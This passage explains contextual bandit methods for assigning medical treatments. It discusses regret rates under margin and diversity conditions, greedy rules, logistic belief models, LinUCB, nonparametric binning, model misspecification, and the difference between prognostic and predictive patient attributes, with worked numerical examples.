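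They found that regret depends mainly on how many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose the share of patients within a small distance $\delta$ of the threshold $\theta$ is at most proportional to $\delta^\alpha$. An attribute with an ordinary smooth distribution has $\alpha=1$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer patients are near the threshold, while a smaller $\alpha$ allows patients to bunch around it.

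| Patients near the threshold | Regret grows like | Wrong choices grow like |
|---|---|---|
| Very few ($\alpha=3$) | bounded | bounded |
| Ordinary distribution ($\alpha=1$) | $\log n$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| Many ($\alpha=1/2$) | $n^{1/4}$ | $n^{3/4}$ |

A rough calculation explains the middle row. Once $t$ patients have had the new treatment, the estimate of $\theta$ is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt t$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes. Only patients within about that distance of $\theta$ are likely to get the wrong treatment, and their share is proportional to $1/\sqrt t$. Each of them loses no more than about $\sigma/\sqrt t$. The expected loss per patient is therefore proportional to $1/t$, and the total over $n$ patients is proportional to $\log n$. The number of wrong choices is proportional to the sum of $1/\sqrt t$, which is about $2\sqrt n$.

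So the doctor makes far more wrong choices than in Lai and Robbins's model, where the number of wrong choices grows only with $\log n$. But most of them are for patients for whom the two treatments are nearly equal, and these patients lose very little, whereas in Lai and Robbins's model every patient on a given inferior treatment loses the same amount on average.

### Two unknown treatments

In a 2013 paper, *A Linear Response Bandit Problem*, Goldenshluger and Zeevi allowed both treatments to be unknown and patients to have several attributes. The mean outcome on each treatment is a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes, with different unknown weights for each treatment. They proved that the smallest possible worst-case regret again grows with $\log n$, under two main conditions:

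- The *margin condition* limits the number of patients in doubt. The share of patients whose mean outcomes on the two treatments differ by less than $\rho$ must be at most proportional to $\rho$, for small $\rho$. This corresponds to $\alpha=1$ above.
- The *diversity condition* concerns the other patients. Those who do clearly better on A must vary enough in their attributes for the doctor to estimate all of A's weights from them alone, and the same must hold for B.

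In one contextual bandit rule, the doctor tries each treatment at preset times that become exponentially rarer. The doctor keeps two sets of estimates, one from patients treated at those times and one from all patients. If the first set shows a clear difference between the treatments for the current patient, the doctor chooses the treatment that looks better. Otherwise, the doctor uses the second set, which is more precise because it includes many more patients.

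The proof covers only very large trials. For example, the guarantee starts only after more than 65,000 patients when there is a single attribute between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the margin condition holds for differences $\rho$ up to 1. Sklar says medical applications typically have 100 to 10,000 patients. In simulations with 250 to 7,500 patients, however, regret already grew roughly in line with $\log n$. Each tenfold increase in patients added about 25 units of lost outcome with two attributes and about 195 with twelve.

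The margin condition may fail if the treatments are almost equally good for a large share of patients, and regret can then grow as fast as $\sqrt n$. Qian, Ing and Liu argue in *Adaptive Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandit Problem with High-dimensional Covariates* that this case deserves attention because people run larger studies to find smaller differences. Their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate either way, so the doctor doesn't need to know in advance whether the condition holds.

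Kim and colleagues state that if the best treatment changes somewhere within the range of contexts, the regret of any generally reliable rule grows at least as fast as $(\log n)^2$, which is worse than $\log n$. They also state that their own procedure attains the $(\log n)^2$ rate. For 1,000 patients, $\log n$ is about 7 and its square about 48. Lai, in the lecture slides *Multi-armed Bandits with Covariates*, adds the condition that mean outcomes and Kullback–Leibler divergences change smoothly near the boundary where the best treatment changes.

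A linear model with normally distributed noise appears to meet that condition, yet Goldenshluger and Zeevi's rule has regret of order $\log n$ in that model, so the two results seem to conflict. The logarithmic rate seems more likely to be right for the linear model, since Goldenshluger and Zeevi's proof is explicit and the rough calculation above gives the same rate. A squared logarithm would make sense if the doctor incurred the Lai–Robbins regret separately at every distance from the boundary. That regret is proportional to $(\log n)/\Delta$ for a gap of $\Delta$, and integrating $(\log n)/\Delta$ over gaps from $1/\sqrt n$ to 1 gives $\frac12(\log n)^2$. In a linear model, patients far from the boundary help to locate it, so the doctor avoids most of this regret.

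### When a greedy rule is enough

Many doctors would consider it unethical to give a patient a treatment that currently looks worse for that patient. This makes greedy rules attractive, because they always give the treatment with the higher predicted outcome. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) worked out when such rules are good enough in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*. In their main model, the mean outcome on treatment $a$ is $x^\top\beta_a$, a weighted sum of the patient's attributes $x$, and the doctor estimates the weights $\beta_a$ by ordinary regression.

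They proved that with two treatments, the regret of this rule grows only with $\log n$ if the margin condition and a condition called *covariate diversity* both hold. The second condition requires a constant $\lambda_0>0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(E\left[XX^\top\,\mathbf 1\{X^\top u\ge 0\}\right]\right)\ge\lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

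The vector $u$ stands for the difference between the two treatments' estimated weights. Patients with $X^\top u>0$ get the first treatment and those with $X^\top u<0$ get the second. The condition therefore means that each treatment goes to a fixed share of patients, however wrong the current estimates are, and that these patients vary enough for the estimates to keep improving. Exploration comes from the random arrival of different patients. This logarithmic result is the second that is hard to reconcile with the squared-log bound.

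*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that in linear models with enough diversity, the greedy rule almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. Bastani and colleagues also cite a comparison on 524 public datasets, some medical, in which a greedy rule beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

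Covariate diversity is a strong assumption in medicine because it rules out a constant term in the model. If every attribute is measured from its average, a model without a constant makes the two treatments equally good for the average patient. Treatments often differ in their average effect, and a model that allows for this needs a constant for each treatment. With these constants, a few bad early results can make one treatment look worse for every possible patient, and a greedy doctor would never give it again.

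When the diversity condition fails, or when there are more than two treatments, the greedy rule still succeeds with some probability, but otherwise it can settle permanently on a wrong rule. Its average regret can then grow in proportion to $n$. To avoid this, Bastani and colleagues propose *Greedy-First*. The doctor starts with the greedy rule and regularly tests whether each treatment is being given to a varied enough set of patients. If not, the doctor switches to an algorithm that explores. This keeps regret to the order of $\log n$ for any number of treatments, even without the diversity condition.

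### When contexts vary too little

In the two-group example no patient is near a boundary, because the treatments' success rates differ by 40 points for everyone. Regret can still grow without limit in such a setting, although Woodroofe's model might suggest that it should stay bounded. Goldenshluger and Zeevi prove this in *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information*, for a context with just two equally common values. The number of wrong choices must grow with $\log n$ in the worst case, as it does without any context.

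Their proof compares two possible worlds. With made-up scores for how well patients do, and with age group as the context, the worlds could look like this:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| First world: A | **50** | 50 |
| First world: B | 40 | **60** |
| Second world: A | 50 | **70** |
| Second world: B | **60** | 60 |

The best treatment for each group is in bold. In the first world, the best rule is to give younger patients A and older patients B. A doctor who does this sees average scores of 50 and 60. In the second world, the same rule is wrong for every patient but produces the same averages. The only way to tell the worlds apart is to give some younger patients B or some older patients A, and in the first world those patients would get the worse treatment. A greedy doctor who starts with the wrong rule in the second world may therefore never find out that it is wrong.

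Goldenshluger and Zeevi also show that a separate Lai–Robbins bandit for each group is as good as any other method here, up to a constant factor. The doctor loses the chance to explore less because of the lack of variety, but treating the groups differently is still worthwhile. In the earlier example, it yields close to 800 successes instead of 600.

Age in years would give the doctor more information than two age groups do. If the outcome on A follows a straight line in age, results from patients aged 30 to 64 determine the line's height and slope, so the doctor can predict how a 75-year-old would do on A without trying it. With only two age groups, the best rule gives each treatment to just one group, so the results provide a single point on each treatment's line, which is not enough to determine its slope.

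One point can be enough if the doctor already knows the slope. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor showed in 2005 that regret can stay bounded even when the context takes only a few values, provided that each treatment has one unknown parameter and is the best choice for some patients. In either case the doctor relies on an assumed line to predict A's effect in older patients, who may never have received it.

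## Why does the model need a formula linking attributes to outcomes?

Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as diabetes, smoking and earlier surgery, define 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of patient. With two treatments, a doctor who estimated a separate success rate for each kind would need 2,097,152 estimates. Even a trial of 10,000 patients would include fewer than 1% of the kinds. Attributes tend to occur together, which reduces the problem a little, but Wang and Powell had data on only 212 knee replacements, with nearly 2,000 recorded diagnoses and procedures, and no two of their patients were alike.

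A *parametric belief model* links patients' attributes to their outcomes through a formula with a fixed number of unknown quantities, which every patient's outcome helps to estimate. The doctor can then predict how a new patient will do from earlier patients who shared only some of the same attributes.

### The logistic model

Wang and Powell first turn each patient and each treatment into a list of numbers called *features*. A feature might be the patient's age, or it might be 1 for a diabetic and 0 for everyone else. Each treatment has a feature that is 1 when the doctor gives that treatment. Every feature $\phi_j$ has an unknown weight $w_j$, and the probability of success is

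$$P(\text{success}\mid x,a)=\sigma\Big(w_0+\sum_{j} w_j\,\phi_j(x,a)\Big),\qquad \sigma(b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}.$$

The sum can be any number, and the *link function* $\sigma$ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. In this section, $\sigma$ means this function, not a standard deviation. Adding 1 to the sum raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but raises a rate of 90% only to 96%.

With twenty attributes and two treatments, the model has 23 weights instead of two million success rates. It needs so few because it assumes that each attribute adds the same amount to the sum regardless of the patient's other attributes. Without interaction terms, it also assumes that this amount is the same for both treatments.

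### Learning from one patient

The doctor's belief about each weight is a normal distribution with mean $m_j$ and precision $q_j$. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it grows as the doctor becomes more certain. For a single success rate, updating a beta prior gave another beta distribution, but here the exact posterior has no simple form. Wang and Powell use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature at that peak. This normal distribution becomes the prior for the next patient, so the doctor doesn't need to refit the model to all the earlier data.

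Let $y$ be +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The new means are the weights that minimise

$$\frac12\sum_j q_j(w_j-m_j)^2+\log\left(1+e^{-y\sum_j w_j\phi_j}\right).$$

The first part penalises moving away from the old beliefs, and the second penalises fitting the new outcome badly. Wang and Powell's paper prints "arg max" here, which must be a slip. The first part grows without limit as the weights move away from their old means, so the expression has no maximum. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* reverses the signs and correctly maximises the result.

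The same paper shows how to find the answer quickly. Let $p$ be the probability, under the new weights, of the outcome that did not happen. Then

$$m_j^{\text{new}}=m_j+\frac{y\,p\,\phi_j}{q_j},\qquad q_j^{\text{new}}=q_j+p(1-p)\,\phi_j^2.$$

However many features there are, $p$ is the only unknown, so a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. A surprising outcome moves the weights further than an expected one, and an uncertain weight moves further than a well-established one. If a feature is 0 for this patient, its weight does not move.

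Suppose everyone gets the same treatment and the model has just two features, being under 65 and being a non-smoker, with no constant. Both weights start with mean 0 and precision 1. The first patient is a non-smoker under 65 and recovers. Then $p$ must satisfy $p=1/(1+e^{2p})$, which gives about 0.337. Each mean rises from 0 to 0.337, and each precision rises from 1 to 1 + 0.337 × 0.663, or about 1.22. (With so few features one can also compute the exact posterior means numerically. They are about 0.36, so the approximation is reasonably close.)

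To predict the next outcome, the doctor has to allow for the uncertainty in the weights. If the sum for the next patient has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the predicted success rate is approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

For a smoker under 65, $\mu$ is 0.337 and $s^2$ is 1/1.22, or 0.82, so the prediction is 0.57. The table compares this with separate estimates for each kind of patient, starting from uniform priors.

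| Next patient | Before any results | Logistic model, after one success | Separate estimates, after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker under 65 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Smoker under 65 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Non-smoker 65 or over | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Smoker 65 or over | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The prediction formula comes from replacing $\sigma(b)$ with $\Phi(\alpha b)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both papers print $\alpha=\pi/8$, or about 0.39, but their final formula requires $\alpha^2=\pi/8$, so $\alpha$ should be about 0.63, which gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The error does not affect the predictions, because the final formula is correct.

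Learning is slow even with the formula. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, each success or failure adds at most 1/4 to the precision of a yes-or-no feature's weight. After 100 patients with the feature, the precision is at most 26, so the weight's standard deviation is still about 0.2. For a patient with a success rate near 50%, this weight alone makes the estimated rate uncertain by about 5 percentage points.

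### What the diagonal covariance discards

Wang and Powell keep a mean and a precision for each weight but not the correlations between weights, so they keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The doctor can learn about the sum of the two weights from the first patient's recovery, but not how much each weight contributed. The variance of the difference between the weights should therefore stay at its starting value of 2. The diagonal update lowers it to 1.63, as if the doctor had learned something about the difference.

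This affects what the doctor learns from the next patient. Suppose a smoker under 65 fails to recover. Being under 65 now looks less helpful, so more of the credit for the first recovery should go to not smoking. With the full matrix, the mean weight for non-smoking rises from 0.34 to 0.41, almost exactly the value from refitting the model to both patients. With the diagonal version, it stays at 0.34 because the second patient was a smoker.

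If treatment B has gone mostly to very sick patients, its failures may be due to B or to the sickness. If treatment A later fails in very sick patients too, the model should attribute less of the earlier failure to B. But the diagonal update changes B's weight only when someone gets B, and a doctor who thinks B is poor will seldom give it.

*Optimal Learning* gives two reasons for using a diagonal matrix: it is simpler to compute, and it is equivalent to a standard penalty on large weights. The equivalence justifies starting with independent weights, but not keeping them independent after the data have linked them. How much simpler the computation is depends on the number of weights. A full matrix has 500,500 distinct entries for 1,000 weights, but fewer than 1,300 for the roughly 50 that Wang and Powell used after reducing their list of features. A matrix that small is easy to store, but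 their method of choosing treatments requires many trial updates for each patient, so a diagonal matrix still saves some computing time.

### Should treatments share weights?

The best-known alternative keeps the full matrix but fits a separate model for each treatment. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, introduced an algorithm called LinUCB for choosing which news story to show a visitor to Yahoo's front page. In its simplest form, the mean outcome on treatment $a$ is $x^\top\theta_a$, a weighted sum of the attributes $x$ with weights that apply only to that treatment. LinUCB estimates them by *ridge regression*, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights:

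$$\hat\theta_a=A_a^{-1}b_a,\qquad A_a=I+\sum x_ix_i^\top,\qquad b_a=\sum x_iy_i.$$

The sums run over the earlier patients who got treatment $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. LinUCB then picks the treatment with the highest value of

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a+c\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x},$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. The square root measures how uncertain the prediction is for this particular patient.

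In the two-feature example, with a recovery scored as 1, both weights become 1/3 after the first patient. The square root falls from 1.41 to 0.82 for a patient with both features, and from 1 to 0.82 for a patient with only one. So LinUCB also uses data from one patient to estimate outcomes for others who share an attribute. But because it has no link function, it can predict success rates below 0 or above 1.

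Separate models for each treatment share no information between treatments. They also need more weights. With twenty attributes, a constant and five treatments, they have 105 weights, while Wang and Powell's additive model has 26. To share information between stories, Li and colleagues also tested a *hybrid* version, which adds a second weighted sum whose weights are the same for all stories. The features in this sum describe both the reader and the story, so clicks on one political story can help to predict clicks on another.

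They compared the methods on about 36 million recorded visits. The table gives each method's click rate as a multiple of the rate for randomly chosen stories, both when the algorithm could learn from all the data and when it could learn from only part of it.

| Method | All data | 10% of data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free UCB | 1.594 | 1.541 | 1.354 |
| Separate UCB for each of five reader groups | 1.781 | 1.636 | 1.398 |
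| LinUCB, separate models | 1.795 | 1.655 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.675 | 1.482 |

Sharing weights helped most when data were scarce. With all the data, the separate models did better, probably because the benefit of sharing weights no longer outweighed the restrictions it imposes. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences at 10% may be due to chance.

The separate linear models barely beat a separate bandit for each group. This was not a fair test of linear models, because Li and colleagues had reduced each reader's attributes to degrees of membership in the same five groups, and most readers belonged mainly to one.

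Medical trials are closer to the scarce-data case. Sklar estimates that internet applications get between 10,000 and a billion clicks, so even the smallest have about as many clicks as a large medical trial has patients. Doctors could similarly share information between drugs by giving those of the same class a common feature, which Wang and Powell's model allows.

### Doing without a formula

Statisticians have also developed *nonparametric* methods, which do not assume a straight line or any other particular formula for outcomes. These methods assume only that similar patients have similar outcomes. *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates* (Rigollet and Zeevi, 2010) studies a version in which the doctor divides the range of each attribute into equal intervals. Each combination of intervals forms a bin, and the doctor runs a separate UCB rule in each bin.

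Wider bins contain more patients, but the patients in them are less alike. Rigollet and Zeevi's formula for the number of intervals balances bin size against similarity. The table shows the results for 10,000 patients, assuming that mean outcomes never change faster than some fixed rate as the attributes vary, and that the share of patients close to a tie between the treatments is the ordinary size described in the previous section.

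| Attributes | Intervals per attribute | Bins | Average patients per bin | Regret grows roughly like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | $n^{1/3}$ |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 400 | $n^{1/2}$ |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 313 | $n^{5/7}$ |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | $n^{5/6}$ |

With ten attributes, the doctor would put everyone in one bin and so ignore the attributes. With twenty, a doctor following the formula would need about 76 million patients, more than a century of American knee replacements, before splitting each attribute even once. The formula is designed for very large $n$ and ignores constant factors, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

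Without a formula linking attributes to outcomes, even a cleverer rule could not reduce regret much. Rigollet and Zeevi prove that, for any rule, some outcome patterns that meet their assumptions make regret grow like a power of $n$, whereas under the linear model of the previous section it could grow like $\log n$.

*The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem with Covariates* (Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) improves on fixed bins by adapting their size. The doctor starts with large bins, drops treatments that do significantly worse, and splits a bin only when the remaining treatments are hard to tell apart. This achieves the best possible growth rate on both easy and hard problems, but the rate still worsens as the number of attributes rises.

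With two treatments, regret would grow at the same rate even if the doctor could see how every patient would have done on both. The regret in these models therefore comes mainly from having to learn two unknown curves while assuming so little about their shape, and better exploration can do little to reduce it.

Local regression is less crude than bins. Kim, Lai and Xu use it in the procedure described in the previous section, and Sklar gives the details. To predict a patient's outcome, the doctor fits a straight line to the outcomes of earlier patients with similar attributes, giving the most similar patients the most weight. With one attribute, the width of the window of values counted as similar shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$. For 10,000 patients, that is about 0.16 of the attribute's range, again ignoring constant factors.

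If patients are spread evenly, about 3,200 of them lie within that distance on either side. With five attributes and the same window for each, only about 32 are close enough on all five. With ten attributes, the expected number is 0.1. A wider window would include more patients, but they would be less similar.

### When the formula is wrong

A formula can spread errors between patients as well as information. In the earlier example, one recovery raised the prediction for a smoker under 65 from 0.50 to 0.57. If the treatment works only for non-smokers under 65, that increase is a mistake, and a doctor who kept a separate estimate for each combination of attributes would have avoided it.

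*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can go. Two kinds of patient are equally common, one with an attribute of −4 and the other with an attribute of 1. Treatment A has a mean outcome of 1/2 for both kinds and treatment B has a mean outcome of 1/12, so A is better on average for both. But the doctor uses LinUCB and models the outcome as a slope times the attribute, with no constant.

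In this model, a treatment's predicted outcomes at 1 and −4 have opposite signs, so a treatment that looks good for patients at 1 must look bad for patients at −4. Suppose A goes mostly to patients at 1. Its positive outcomes there give it a positive slope, so the model predicts a negative outcome for A at −4, and patients there get B. Their slightly positive outcomes give B a negative slope, so B looks good for them and bad for everyone else. The reverse pattern, with B going to patients at 1 and A to patients at −4, also sustains itself.

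Guo and Xu ran this 2,500 times with 10,000 patients each, always giving each treatment at least a 1% chance of being chosen. The runs settled near one of the two patterns, depending on chance in the early results. Under either pattern, about half of all patients get the worse treatment, and the average outcome is 0.29 instead of 0.50. A context-free bandit would soon have given nearly everyone treatment A.

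Adding a constant for each treatment would fix this example, and Li and colleagues included one in their tests. But whenever the formula is wrong, the estimated weights depend on which patients got each treatment, which in turn depends on earlier estimates. Collecting more data under the same rule may not correct the error. Guo and Xu find that rules are more likely to settle into a single pattern if the odds of each treatment change gradually with the estimates instead of jumping, although that pattern may not be the best one.

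People keep using simple models that are probably wrong because, when data are few and noisy, these models can predict better overall than more realistic models with many more weights. A simple model has a systematic error, but its estimates vary less by chance.

Sklar is more optimistic, arguing from Taylor's theorem that a linear or logistic model may be nearly right in practice. Over a short enough range, any smooth curve is close to a straight line. Doctors should enrol only patients for whom the better treatment is truly uncertain, and these patients may be quite similar to each other. As the answer becomes clear for some of them, the remaining group becomes narrower.

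Suppose a treatment's success rate peaks at 70% at age 60 and falls along a smooth curve to 50% at ages 40 and 80. If patients are spread evenly between 40 and 80, the best-fitting straight line is wrong by up to 13 percentage points. If the trial includes only patients between 55 and 65, a quarter of that age range, the best-fitting line is wrong by less than one point, a sixteenth of the earlier error.

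This argument requires a few continuous attributes, as Sklar acknowledges. Most of the patient features in Wang and Powell's data are yes-or-no records of a diagnosis or a procedure. A patient either has diabetes or does not, so we can't narrow the range until the effect of diabetes becomes a straight line. Taylor's theorem also gives no reason to think that the effects of diabetes and smoking add together. A doctor who relies on the formula for such patients should at least check whether it correctly predicts the success rates for common combinations of attributes.

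## Which patient attributes can change the recommended treatment?

An attribute can have a large weight in Wang and Powell's formula without affecting which treatment is best. If smoking halves the chance of recovery on every treatment, the best treatment is the same for smokers and non-smokers. Medical statisticians call such an attribute *prognostic*, because it predicts how a patient will fare whichever treatment they receive. A *predictive* attribute changes how well one treatment does relative to another.

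### A medical example of each

Doctors who treat metastatic kidney cancer use a prognostic score from the International Metastatic Renal Cell Carcinoma Database Consortium. *Risk–benefit trade-offs and precision utilities in phase I-II clinical trials* describes how the score combines factors such as anaemia, high blood calcium and the time from diagnosis to treatment to sort patients into favourable, intermediate and poor risk groups.

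In advanced colorectal cancer, the drug cetuximab helps patients whose tumours lack a mutation in the K-ras gene but does little for those whose tumours have it. *A simulation study on estimating biomarker–treatment interaction effects in randomized trials* reports that researchers found this link only afterwards, in data from randomised trials meant to compare the treatments overall.

Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers*, illustrate the two terms with a formula. Let $T$ be 1 for a patient on a new treatment and 0 for a patient on the old one. The mean outcome is

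$$\alpha_1X_1+\alpha_2X_2+(\beta_2X_2+\beta_3X_3)\,T.$$

For a success-or-failure outcome, this is the sum inside the logistic function. Switching a patient to the new treatment adds $\beta_2X_2+\beta_3X_3$. $X_1$ does not appear in this change, so it is purely prognostic. $X_3$ is purely predictive, and $X_2$ is both. The products $X_2T$ and $X_3T$ are *interaction terms*.

A high response rate among patients with a marker does not prove that the marker is predictive, because the same patients might also respond well to the alternative treatment. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, therefore requires a randomised trial with a comparison treatment, measurement of the marker in both arms and a formal test of the interaction between marker and treatment.

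Even a predictive attribute may not change the recommended treatment. Suppose treatment A works in 80% of patients with a marker and 60% of those without it, while treatment B works in 50% of both groups. A's advantage is three times as large in patients with the marker, but A is still the better treatment in both groups. *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* calls this a quantitative interaction and points out that treatment choice requires a *qualitative* interaction, in which the better treatment differs between patients.

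### Why Wang and Powell's formula has one best treatment

The formula that Wang and Powell write out adds a part for the patient and a part for the treatment. Call the patient part, including the constant, $u(x)$ and the treatment part $v(a)$. Then

$$P(\text{success}\mid x,a)=\sigma\big(u(x)+v(a)\big).$$

The link function $\sigma$ is increasing, so treatment $a$ has a higher success rate than treatment $b$ exactly when $u(x)+v(a)>u(x)+v(b)$. The patient term $u(x)$ cancels, leaving $v(a)>v(b)$, which is the same for every patient. The treatment with the largest $v(a)$ is therefore best for everyone, and no personalised rule can do better than giving that treatment to every patient.

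The formula for the knee study has the same structure. The patient part contains the patient's attributes, and the treatment part has one weight for each physician and one for each care facility. Under this formula, the same physician and the same facility are best for every patient, although Wang and Powell argue that the best choice depends on the combination of patient, physician, facility and treatment plan. Their more general notation, $\phi(x,a)$, allows features that combine a patient attribute with a treatment, but they never specify any. They also simulated their test outcomes from a weight vector, apparently of the same additive form. If so, one of the 20 physicians was the best choice for every simulated patient.

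The proof assumes that the doctor cares only about the chance of success. Suppose a drug adds 1 to the sum, which raises the chance of success by 23 percentage points for a patient who starts at 50%, but by only 6 for one who starts at 90%. If its side effects are as bad as a 10-point loss, only the first patient should take it. A purely prognostic attribute can therefore help decide who should get extra treatment. It can also matter when the best physician cannot treat everyone, since the physician's skill adds the most successes among patients whose chances are near 50%. Wang and Powell's model does not limit how many patients a physician can treat or include a separate penalty for side effects.

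### Choices can still differ while the doctor is learning

The doctor doesn't know the true weights. In the logistic model, uncertainty about a weight pulls the predicted success rate towards 50%, which lowers the prediction for a patient with good prospects and raises it for a patient with poor ones.

Suppose many patients have received treatment A and few have received treatment B. The table gives the predicted success rates for two patients, one with a patient part of +2 and one with −2, ignoring uncertainty in the patient part.

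| | Mean weight | Variance of weight | Good prospects (+2) | Poor prospects (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.05 | **89.8%** | 14.4% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 84.5% | **15.5%** |

A doctor who always gives the treatment with the higher predicted success rate would give A to the first patient and B to the second. B might be much better or much worse than A, and a patient whose treatment is likely to fail anyway has more to gain than to lose from trying B. If the doctor were as certain about B's weight as about A's, A would have the higher predicted success rate for both patients, so these differences in choice disappear as the doctor learns.

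Wang and Powell's own rule also counts how much the doctor would learn from a result, which depends on the patient too. In Thompson sampling with the additive model, by contrast, the patient part is the same for every treatment in each random draw of the weights, so it cancels when the treatments are compared. At any given point in the trial, the odds of each treatment therefore don't depend on the next patient's attributes.

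### Fitting the two-group example

In the earlier example, treatment A works in 80% of patients under 65 and 40% of older patients, while treatment B works in 40% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients. Suppose a trial gives each treatment to 100 patients in each age group, and the success rates match these exactly. The additive model has a constant, a weight for being 65 or over and a weight for treatment B.

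Ordinary logistic regression chooses weights that make the predicted number of successes equal the actual number among all patients, among older patients and among patients on B. The actual successes are 240 out of 400, 120 out of 200 and 120 out of 200. All three rates are 60%, so predicting 60% for everyone matches them. The constant is therefore $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$, and the other two weights are zero.

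An interaction term equal to 1 for older patients on B, and 0 for everyone else, lets the model fit all four rates:

| | Actual rate | Additive model | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 65 | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| A, 65 and over | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B, under 65 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B, 65 and over | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The constant is now 1.39, the weights for age and for B are both −1.79, and the interaction weight is 3.58. Giving B instead of A changes the sum by −1.79 for a younger patient and by −1.79 + 3.58 = +1.79 for an older one. The doctor therefore gives A to younger patients and B to older ones, which is the best rule. The additive model would predict 60% for everyone, however large the trial was.

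### What interactions cost

With 31 patient attributes and 20 physicians, Wang and Powell's model needs 1 + 31 + 20 = 52 weights, not counting those for facilities. Letting every attribute interact with every physician adds 31 × 20 = 620 more, for a total of 672. Their data cover 212 patients, so this larger model would have about three weights per patient.

If these patients were divided equally, each physician would treat about eleven of them. If half the patients have some attribute, about five of the eleven do, and only those five directly show how the physician does with such patients. Each result adds at most 1/4 to the precision of the weight for the interaction between physician and attribute. If that weight's standard deviation starts at 1, it would still be at least 0.67 after all five results, and a shift of that size would change a 50% success rate by about 16 points.

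Estimating an interaction takes more patients than estimating an overall treatment difference, even with only two treatments. Suppose $n$ patients divide equally among the four combinations of two treatments and two age groups, and outcomes have variance $s^2$. The overall difference between the treatments compares two averages of $n/2$ patients, so its variance is $4s^2/n$. The interaction is the treatment difference in one age group minus the difference in the other. It combines four averages of $n/4$ patients, so its variance is $16s^2/n$. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the overall difference therefore takes four times as many patients.

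Dropping unimportant attributes first would leave fewer to learn about, but the usual method can discard attributes that matter for the choice of treatment. Wang and Powell grouped 979 diagnoses into 608 clusters, then used *LASSO*, a form of regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, to select the 31 features that best predicted success. In the two-group example, if half of each age group gets each treatment, 60% of each group recovers. Age then doesn't predict recovery, so this kind of selection would give it a weight of zero and drop it, even though it is the only attribute that matters for the choice.

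The example is an extreme case. Schuessler, Sverdrup and Tibshirani (2025) observe that prognostic factors are frequently also predictive, and use this to guide the search for differences in treatment effect. It is therefore sensible to start with prognostic attributes when looking for interactions, but this will miss some attributes that are purely predictive.

### What prognostic attributes are still good for

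Prognostic attributes make treatments easier to compare because they explain some of the variation between patients. Suppose an attribute divides patients into two equal groups with success rates of 70% and 30%. The variance of an outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across all patients, but 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 within each group. A trial that compares treatments within the groups can reach the same precision with about 16% fewer patients.

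Momal, Trichelair and colleagues describe this gain in power for randomised trials. For a trial's primary analysis, the European Medicines Agency accepts a version of the method that adjusts for each patient's predicted outcome.

In a contextual bandit, prognostic attributes also protect against bias, because the patient's context affects who gets which treatment. In the earlier table, the doctor gave the less familiar treatment, B, to the patient with poor prospects. Suppose this happens often, although the two treatments are in fact equally good:

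| | Good prospects | Poor prospects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered on A | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% |
| Recovered on B | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 48% |

B looks 24 points worse if the analysis ignores the patients' prospects, even though both treatments succeed in 80% of patients with good prospects and 40% of those with poor prospects. A belief model that includes the prognostic attribute can correct for the difference in patients, provided its formula is roughly right. This works better when an algorithm assigned the treatments than with old hospital records, because the algorithm can use only recorded attributes, while a physician may have chosen a treatment for unrecorded reasons.

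### Using what doctors already know

If doctors knew that only three of the 31 attributes could be predictive, they would need 60 interaction weights instead of 620. *Learning Personalized Treatment Strategies with Predictive and Prognostic Covariates* (Alban, Chick and Zoumpoulis, *Management Science*) presents an adaptive trial designed around such knowledge. The trial's main purpose is to find a good treatment rule for future patients, though one extension also counts the outcomes of patients in the trial.

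*Estimating Value of Information Arm Allocation Indices* (2024), by the same three researchers, sets out the model. In slightly simplified notation, the mean outcome of treatment $a$ for a patient with attributes $x_1,\dots,x_m$ is

$$\mu(a,x)=\xi_{00}w_{00}+\xi_{a0}w_{a0}+\sum_{l=1}^m\xi_{0l}w_{0l}x_l+\sum_{l=1}^m\xi_{al}w_{al}x_l.$$

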